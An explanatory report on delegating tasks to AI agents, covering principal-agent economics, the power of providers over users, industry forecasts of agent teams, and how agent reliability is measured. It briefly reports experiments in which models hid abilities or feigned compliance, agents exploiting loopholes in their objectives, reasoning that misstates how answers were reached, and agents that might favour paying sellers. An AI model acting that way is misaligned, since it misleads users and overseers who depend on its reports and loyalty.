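# Delegating to AI agents: reliability, dependence and the division of power between users and providers

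## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools and online accounts. People use agents to write code, shop, book travel and handle correspondence. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. The user is the person the agent acts for, and the provider is the company that supplies the agent and sets its price, defaults and limits. Economists and organisation theorists have long studied how one person can rely on another to act for them when the two have different knowledge and goals. Many of their findings also apply to AI agents, with some exceptions.

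### From answering to acting

Most current agents are built on a large language model, the same kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies. They differ from chatbots in what surrounds the model. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, an agent keeps a persistent state between interactions, plans in several steps, uses outside tools to carry out the plan, and can act without a person's approval at each step. A chatbot in the strict sense has neither the tools nor the persistent state. The same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, depending on what the user connects to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a tool for it and, where the tool needs them, supplies login details or access tokens.

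Suppose a user asks an agent to get her to New York for a meeting on Thursday, within company policy. The instruction is too vague to book from. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, observes that "company policy" leaves open whose policy applies and which of its restrictions govern the booking. An airline's system needs a date, a fare and a set of conditions. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," Andrew Jordan of Travelport, a company that links airlines to booking sites, told Mills. The agent can guess the missing details or ask the user for them, and this is the easiest point for her to step in.

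The agent turns the instruction into a plan: find the time of the meeting in the user's calendar, search for flights that land before it, compare fares, look for a hotel, and pay. If the agent displays the plan, she can remove a step. The agent then opens a browser or queries a booking system, reads the results, and revises the plan if the early flight is full. She may be able to watch it work. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, users of that product, which OpenAI launched in 2025, could follow the agent's actions on a simulated desktop, take over, and hand control back. The agent could also ask for feedback, and in some cases it continued if it received none.

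Up to this point a mistake does little harm, but that changes once the agent works inside her account. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, the writer asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to book a flight on an airline site where the writer was already logged in. The agent chose the fare class, entered the writer's personal details, paused for confirmation because the writer had told it to, and then paid with the card stored in the airline account.

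Four companies, including Mastercard and Travelport, have since built the pause for user approval into the payment process. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live test they announced on 12 November 2026. The user approved one exact booking at one exact price, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so that a mismatch would stop the payment. The agent never saw the card number. This was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a commercial service. Personal agents already on sale, several of which *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes, also check with the user before consequential steps such as purchases.

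Once the ticket is issued, she can only undo the purchase, and only if the fare allows it. An approval screen protects well against buying the wrong ticket, but it doesn't show her the flights the agent passed over.

### Authority as well as work

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, and make clear the roles, limits, intent and grounds for trust. The paper distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into smaller ones, which transfers no authority.

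An AI agent's authority comes from its user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes the agent as a proxy inside the user's account, acting within the user's permission and doing things the user could have done by hand. Whether such software is an agent in the legal sense is a separate question. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, stresses that a delegate has discretion, meaning room for judgment within bounds and under supervision, and that the person delegating can revise the arrangement. Software uses discretion when it picks a flight, but not when it executes a command to press a particular button.

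The framework of Tomašev and colleagues follows a delegated task from beginning to end, starting with how to split it. They propose a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which a piece of work is delegated only if someone can check the result. A piece that is too subjective, expensive or complex to check is split further. It is easy to check that a flight "lands before ten and costs under $400". A request for "a pleasant hotel" has to be split into a star rating, a distance and a noise score, which together may still miss what the user meant. They accept that highly subjective tasks need several rounds of feedback and a person to supply the values.

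The delegator then chooses who does each piece, weighing cost, speed, privacy and the chance of success. They favour open markets, in which agents and people bid for work, over central registers, which they think would not scale. Negotiating and checking also take time and resources, so this process is not worth using for tasks below a certain level of complexity. Private users today rarely see such a market. They pick a provider, and the provider's software makes most of the remaining choices.

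An agent's permissions should depend on the stakes. It can have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but for sensitive work it should get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it passes part of the job to another agent, it should pass on only the access that part requires. For example, a sub-agent looking for hotels needs the dates of the trip but not a passport number.

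The delegator can monitor the outcome alone or follow the process, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. Monitoring is harder when work passes down a chain. If agent A delegates work to B, and B delegates some of it to C, A usually can't observe C directly and must rely on B's signed report. The task closes once the result is verified. The delegator may inspect the result, pay an outside auditor, demand a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the result and reward those in the majority. Some errors surface only later, so the proposed scheme also includes deposits and a period for disputes.

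Accountability follows the same chain in reverse. If C fails, B answers to A and seeks redress from C. Nobody can expect a user to audit the fifth agent in line, so the authors propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. They also warn against putting a person into the chain just to take the blame, a role that a badly designed approval button could easily create.

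All this is a proposed design with no experimental support, and much of the technology it needs is missing. The paper's own review of the technical standards that agents use identifies these gaps. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, grants access on an all-or-nothing basis. A2A, a standard for coordinating agents, accepts a task as complete once the agent marks it complete. The payment standard AP2 can prove that a user authorised the spending but cannot check the quality of what she received. Mastercard's test in November made progress on authorisation but not on checking quality.

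### Principals and agents

In economics, the person who delegates is the principal and the person who acts is the agent. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that the relationship has costs whenever the two differ in interests or information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises these costs as the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still chooses differently than the principal would have. Giving an AI agent wider powers reduces monitoring costs because the user reviews less, but it raises the residual loss because more can go wrong.

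Most problems with delegation come from hidden information and hidden action. A human travel agent may know which fares earn a commission when the client does not, which is hidden information. The agent's effort is hidden too, so a client who sees a mediocre fare cannot tell whether the market was bad that day or the agent searched for only five minutes. The classic remedy for hidden action, from work by Holmström in 1979 that *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) restates, is to tie the agent's pay to the visible outcome. The principal, here the client, chooses a payment schedule that the agent will accept and under which he does best for himself by making the effort she wants.

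Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, took up a different question, namely who really decides when one side knows more. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal and an agent must choose among projects that look identical until somebody studies them. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E, and then takes her favourite, worth B to her. If she has learned nothing but the agent has, which he does with probability e, he recommends his own favourite. That is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between zero and one that measures how far their interests coincide. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

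E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own study.

In the middle term, the principal keeps her veto but has no reason to use it, because any project she picked blindly might be worse. It is therefore rational for her to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

In an invented example, the agent always finds out about the flights (e = 1), and the traveller researches them herself on one trip in five. If α is 0.9, her research raises the average value of a trip from 0.90 to 0.92 of the best available, before counting her time. If α is 0.5, it raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60. So a user who believes that the agent serves her well has little reason to check, and without checking she has little evidence of whether she is right.

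Aghion and Tirole add that a principal with formal authority over too many matters, and too little time for each, loses effective control and endorses many poor projects. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to AI in organisations, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. The traveller is in a similar position to these managers, because the approval screen offers only one option.

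### Where software departs from the model

The first difference is that an AI agent earns no wage, so Holmström's remedy does not apply. Aghion and Tirole's basic model fits better because, for simplicity, they assume an agent who does not respond to money and is motivated only by a private benefit from the project. For an AI agent, "private benefit" has to mean whatever its training and instructions favour.

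Reputation doesn't motivate an AI agent either. Tomašev and colleagues would like agents to carry verifiable records and post deposits that they forfeit for bad work, so that failure reduces their future earnings. But the earnings and the deposit belong to whoever operates the agent, so the incentive acts on that operator.

An agent's interests can differ from the user's even if the agent isn't scheming. The same authors think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite controlled experiments in which models hid abilities or feigned compliance. An agent can still go wrong because its designers gave it an imperfect objective, or because it found a loophole in the one they gave it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) makes no assumption about intentions and treats the agent as a function that turns context and prices into recommendations. On this view, a principal-agent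 problem exists if the agent recommends more expensive options when the context suggests that the user is rich. The user herself supplied that private information, which a principal is not expected to do in the classic model.

A computer can log an agent's every click, which reduces the problem of hidden action for a user who has time to read the logs. But the logs record what the agent did, not why. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even seeing the agent's internal states would not guarantee a reliable reading of its aims, because models can hold information in forms that are hard to interpret. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

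AI models are easy to copy, so a fault in a widely used model can reach all of its users at once, whereas a human travel agent's bad habit harms only her own clients. Asking another copy of the model for a second opinion helps little. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few models a cognitive monoculture and warn that it could lead to cascading failures. They also note that one adversary can create many seemingly unrelated agents to manipulate reputation scores, which makes reputation even less reliable.

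The largest departure is the presence of the provider. Aghion and Tirole mention in passing that a principal can bring an agent's interests closer to her own by recruiting and training the agent. The provider trains an AI agent, so it has more influence over α than the user does. The provider can also change the agent later. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation, and the software that books a trip in April may differ from the software the user came to trust in March. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws the political conclusion that an agent with no ambition of its own is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. In a large firm, the firm's own staff may control these. A private user controls her instructions and some of the permissions, and the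 provider controls most of the rest.

### The parties

A delegated task therefore involves more people than the two in the textbook:

- The user sets the goal, grants the access and lives with the result. She holds the formal authority.
- The provider trains or selects the model, sets the defaults and the price, and can change or withdraw the agent.
- The platform is the shop, airline or messaging service on which the agent acts, and it can refuse. The airline United (2026) announced on 11 November that it would restrict unauthorised third-party agents. It cited exposed account data, unintended purchases and the rule that a human must confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned. It also recommended its own app for the same tasks, so safety may not be its only interest.
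- Other people feel the effects without having delegated anything: the companion whose passport details the agent enters, the colleague whose meeting it moves, the clerk who answers its emails. Some may end up taking orders from software. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics, where algorithms already allocate work to people, and to a growing body of research that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and risks to health.

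## What is promised if everyone directs a team of agents?

The traveller in these examples directs one agent on one errand, while the companies that sell agents describe a standing team of agents for every worker and, for every private person, an assistant that handles most of daily life. They tend to present this as a single future. But an employee whose firm supplies her agents, a consumer who rents one and a hobbyist who runs his own would be in very different positions.

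### Work by exception

In *Satya Nadella* (February 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive what running a big company would be like as agents grew smarter. Nadella said he already used at least ten agents in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and spoke of working with "millions". He said managing them would take more than a chat window. He expected a new kind of inbox, where agents would report exceptions, send notifications and ask for instructions, and a new kind of program, an "agent manager". Agents would do the knowledge work and people would oversee them. He didn't expect this to come quickly, because firms would have to redesign their processes, as they did when emailed spreadsheets replaced faxes and interoffice memos in forecasting. According to Windows Central, he has since argued that firms should treat agents like employees and give them identities.

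Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) extends the idea to every job. It draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, along with LinkedIn data and records of how people use Microsoft's office software. It describes three phases. First, AI helps people do their existing work faster. Then agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and do particular tasks at a person's direction. Finally, people set the direction and agents run whole processes. In a supply chain, for example, agents would handle all the logistics while staff resolved exceptions and managed supplier relations. Microsoft calls a company built on such mixed teams a Frontier Firm, and expects every organisation to be on its way to becoming one within two to five years. Each employee would be an "agent boss" who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them.

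In the survey, 844 of the 9,037 business leaders (about 9%) worked at companies that met Microsoft's criteria for a Frontier Firm. Of these leaders, 71% said their company was thriving, compared with 39% of workers worldwide. These figures can't show that agents made those firms thrive, because the comparison is between leaders at selected firms and workers of all ranks, and because one of the criteria was a belief that agents are key to earning a return on AI. Microsoft also sells the software that an agent boss would use.

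*AI Companies Want to Give You a New Job* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a bolder forecast from Amjad Masad, whose company Replit makes a programming agent. He believes each person will be able to do the job of 100. Once skill is no longer scarce, he expects employees to work as generalists who look for the most useful problem to solve. A salesperson could start up agents to find potential customers, so the firm would not need a separate role for that, and "roles will start to blur". Masad concludes that management will matter less, whereas Microsoft wants everyone to learn it. But his generalists would still have to decide what their agents should do and whether they have done it, so the two views are closer than they seem. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey told AI Frontiers that such workers may spread themselves too thin.

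Microsoft's practical advice is more modest than its forecast. In a guide for agent bosses, it suggests that one person can manage dozens of agents if the agents do repetitive, rule-bound work. Agents that connect to other applications and take actions need more human oversight, and sensitive or strategic work needs more still. Yet the grander visions depend on agents that take actions. In an article for managers, Microsoft gives the example of a data scientist with three agents: one collects new research every day, one helps with statistical analysis, and one drafts briefs.

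The same article cites a field experiment with nearly 800 employees of the consumer goods company P&G, in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on product innovation tasks. This is evidence that AI can replace some of what colleagues contribute. But the participants used AI to help them think through one problem at a time, which is very different from supervising agents that run a process on their own.

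### A personal agent for everyone

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, criticised others in the industry who, by his account, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He wanted each person to have their own superintelligence, a term that usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. It would know them deeply and help them pursue their own goals, such as making things, having adventures or being a better friend. He expected glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears to become people's main computing device.

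In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg writes that everyone will have an agent working around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. His own agent monitors his sleep, gives him feedback as he trains, and plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, ordering the ingredients too. He says users will be able to trust such an agent with all their personal content because nobody else will have access to it, much as encryption works on WhatsApp. He also says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power.

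Zuckerberg also makes the political argument that courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that he skips the case in between, where everyone has access but some people have more than others. The auction makes that case likely, because it gives more computing power to those who will pay more. PPC Land also found no instance of the word "advertising" in the essay, although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in revenue in a single quarter.

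In passages that PPC Land quotes, Zuckerberg describes alignment as making agents share a person's goals and values instead of the company's. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, Meta and its rivals will have solved that problem. This assumes that users can tell whether an agent serves them. But people who trust an agent have little reason to check it, so it can be popular even if it regularly passes over the cheapest ticket.

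### What the companies now sell

Products already exist for part of this. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. According to Colville, they all want to build a single assistant through which people would buy groceries, book holidays, deal with government, control their homes, follow the news and keep in touch with friends.

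OpenAI calls its agents dots. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences as they work together. The user can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a dot detects an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user requested neither task. A dot can therefore choose the task as well as the means, whereas the traveller chose her own errand.

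Google and Microsoft can build on products that people already use. Colville counts 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos, Chrome and Google Pay. He counts 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, including Windows, Outlook, Word, Teams and LinkedIn. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents Meta's agent, Muse, as the product that dots must beat. Colville worries that companies with such reach will control the whole market for agents.

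Private users are only beginning to get "teams" of agents. When dots launched in September, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several of them.

### Who controls the agents

The same product can serve different arrangements. OpenAI rents dots to individuals, and it also switches them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its edition for large organisations, where the employer is the customer.

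An employee's firm picks the provider, pays for the agents and decides what they are allowed to access. Microsoft advises managers to "build those agents, and deploy them to your people" rather than wait for staff to assemble their own teams. Its software also lets a firm see what an agent is doing and whether it makes a difference to the business. In economists' terms, the firm is the principal, and the employee is closer to a foreman, directing agents the firm chose, for the firm's benefit. She may have mixed feelings if the agents do well, since 33% of the leaders in the Work Trend Index survey were considering cuts in headcount.

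A consumer who rents an agent sets its goals and collects the refund. But the provider controls the model, the cloud computer and the price, and she has no purchasing department to negotiate for her.

Some people run their own agents. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept forgetting about groceries and throwing them away. He is building an agent that scans their barcodes, tracks their expiry dates and reminds him to use them. Another part of his system summarises the previous day's important emails, and a third vacuums particular rooms on request. All of it runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Peter Steinberger created. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a similar project from Nous Research, run on the user's own hardware or a cheap rented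 server and connect to messaging apps, email, calendar and files. MK also describes a file, often called soul.md, that sets out how an agent should behave and what it must not do without asking. People who run their own agents can rewrite that file whenever they like.

A user can own an agent but still rent the model that does its reasoning, if the agent sends its questions to a company's model over the internet. To avoid that, he needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters he can download and run without its maker's continuing consent, and a computer powerful enough to run it.

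### How far practice has come

Firms seem to have adopted agents before their employees had teams of them to direct. In the 2025 Work Trend Index, 46% of leaders said their companies were using agents to automate whole workflows or processes, but only 40% of employees were familiar with agents. Some 36% of leaders and 21% of employees expected managing agents to become part of their job within five years. Microsoft acknowledged at the time that most employees were not building agent teams. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and leaders may have overstated their own companies' use of agents.

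Consumer agents have quickly become available to many more people. OpenAI first offered its Dots agents to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, Kanchwala reported at the end of September in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. By 2 December, they had reached the $20-a-month plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Until recently, Colville writes, only technically skilled people used agents for tasks such as booking tennis courts, comparing health insurance plans and registering with a doctor. Hermes Agent users, who run their own agents, had documented 276 uses by May 2026, MK reports. This list of uses that enthusiasts chose to share shows variety, but it can't show how many people rely on such agents or how often the agents fail.

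People disagree about how well the consumer products work for household tasks. In *AI agents have a tech bro problem*, Marsh (2026) argues that they suit people who book a lot of restaurants, while an average household does so about twice a year and wants help with car insurance and energy bills, which he thinks the agents handle poorly. He runs a competing company and gives no measurements. OpenAI advertises dots for this kind of chore, but an advertisement is no better as evidence. Accounts of house-hunting also conflict. In 2025 Alan Chan, a researcher on AI governance, told AI Frontiers that he had asked an agent to list flats in London that met his criteria, and it clicked through random websites in a loop. OpenAI now lists apartment searches among the things a dot will do.

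### What has to be true

Each of these visions includes a forecast of how capable AI will become, but it also depends on other conditions. Its supporters rarely list these conditions, though their own examples show what they are.

- Agents must succeed often enough that the user can leave them alone. Suppose Nadella really had a million agents, and each sent him a single exception a year. He would receive about 2,700 a day, or one every ten seconds or so of an eight-hour day. An inbox of exceptions also shows only the problems that the agents themselves detect.
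- The user must be able to say what she wants and check what she gets. Someone who does the work of 100 people in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each of their jobs, and has to fit the instructions, the corrections and the checking into it. An agent that acts before she asks must also guess what she would have wanted.
- The agent must be loyal, which means that it puts its user's interests ahead of those of its provider and of third parties. A search for a cheaper internet contract is of little use to her if the agent favours companies that pay to be recommended.
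- Other services must admit the agent. A dot can't claim the $300 unless the shop deals with it, and United's restrictions on unauthorised agents show that a platform may refuse.
- The user must be able to leave. A provider can raise the price or change the agent after she has come to depend on it, and a credible threat to go elsewhere is her main protection.
- She must keep a share of the gain. If one employee does the work of 100, somebody benefits from the 99 salaries that the firm no longer needs to pay, and Masad's forecast does not make that person the employee. Nadella expects the big winners to be the industries that use AI and not the technology companies, which could turn out to be true even if wages don't rise.

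For the employee, the last condition is the most doubtful. She also depends heavily on being able to check the work, because she may have to answer for it. Nadella told Patel that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse. Changing provider is a smaller problem at work, at least for the firm. Nadella argued that corporate buyers insist on several suppliers, while one company can sometimes win a whole consumer market. But if the employee changes jobs, she will probably have to leave behind the agents she has trained.

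The consumer depends most on her agent's loyalty and on being able to leave its provider. The agent sees her messages, her purchases and perhaps her bank account, and the company that controls it may earn money from the sellers the agent chooses among. She can tolerate a few failures on small errands if she notices them and can undo them. She also needs shops and airlines to accept her agent, although a large provider may be able to negotiate access for millions of users at once.

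Kurian can inspect OpenClaw's code, change its instructions and, with some effort, replace the model, so he has less need to trust a provider. But he has to rely on his own skill, since nobody else will set the agent's limits or notice its faults. He also has a harder time than a customer of Google or OpenAI getting his agent access to other companies' services, because he has no company to make a deal with an airline for him. Even his email summaries work only as long as Google lets his agent into Gmail.

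## How reliably do agents finish delegated work?

Reliability is how consistently an agent does a task correctly and within its limits, as distinct from whether it can do the task at all. Employees, consumers and hobbyists all need agents they can leave unsupervised, and an average success rate doesn't show whether they can. Suppose two booking agents each succeed on half of all trips. The first always books domestic flights correctly and always fails on international ones, while the second fails at random. A traveller can give the first agent her domestic flights and book the rest herself, but she can't safely leave any booking to the second.

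### How small errors add up

Booking a trip might take an agent twenty steps, from reading the calendar to paying. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake anywhere ruins the booking, it books the trip correctly 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 95% per step, the figure drops to 36%. To get 99% of trips right, the agent could make no more than about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

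This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but catches and fixes half of those errors in time, it gets 60% of trips right instead of 36%.

Many tasks have no obvious number of steps, so researchers measure their length by the time a skilled person would need. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds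 the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that fitted METR's results fairly well at the time. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

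S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 2.6 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to seven minutes. A user who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred could delegate very little to this agent, even though it can complete half of eight-hour tasks.

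Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do Monday's work can't necessarily go on to do Tuesday's. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing the work of both days.

### Where the data depart from the half-life

Ord's rule predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought was within the margin of error. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of less than a fifth.

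In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^a), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and h is the length at which that chance is 50%. If a is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the half-life rule. If a is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of a clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people.

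When a is 0.6, the agent with an eight-hour horizon does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 2.6 hours to 1.2, and its 99% horizon from seven minutes to 25 seconds, but its chance of completing a sixteen-hour job rises from 25% to 35%. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

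*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as in length. In an invented example, an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout any given task, but its half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and sixteen hours on the rest. On average it completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, a 73% success rate at one hour would fall to 53% at two hours and 28% at four. The average falls more slowly in the example because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier ones.

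### Succeeding every time

Running an agent repeatedly on the same task helps separate luck from difficulty. Pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds on all k attempts, which makes it much stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Both booking agents above succeed 50% of the time on average, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second only 6%. One success in four may be enough when the user can easily recognise a right answer, but not when every attempt could buy a ticket.

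Evaluators can estimate pass^k from a modest number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, then both runs succeeded in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice is 40%.

METR's agents fall somewhere between the two booking agents. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. He also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. It would be four times shorter if agents failed purely by chance at a constant rate, and no shorter if they always or never solved a given task. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that an agent always fails, but experience won't protect them from chance failures.

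In Zhao's model, these figures imply that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But this conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested the assumption on an artificial task with two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to work from. If everyday tasks behave the same way, the twenty-step calculation is too optimistic for long jobs, because adding later steps makes the earlier ones harder.

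Repeating a task under identical conditions still leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
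- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks down, when a database changes its date format, or when the user asks it to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

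Outcome consistency on each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task.

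Recent models also state their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. This is a problem for Nadella's inbox of exceptions, because an agent can accurately estimate that it succeeds on 90% of tasks without being able to identify the 10% it fails.

### How far agents get now

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in 2026 they became too long for its test to measure reliably. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, at 14 and a half hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%. After METR corrected a calculation error in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR employee Cotra (2026), gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is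 wide because the model had solved most of the tasks and few long ones remained. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both take the same number of doublings.

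In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

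The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the work that people would delegate. It uses real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21%. This is very fast progress, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional's standard on nearly three projects in five.

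OpenAI has measured how well its agents complete work assigned by its own researchers. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

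Average success rates hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). A researcher who knew only the average would misjudge how far to trust the agents with either kind of task.

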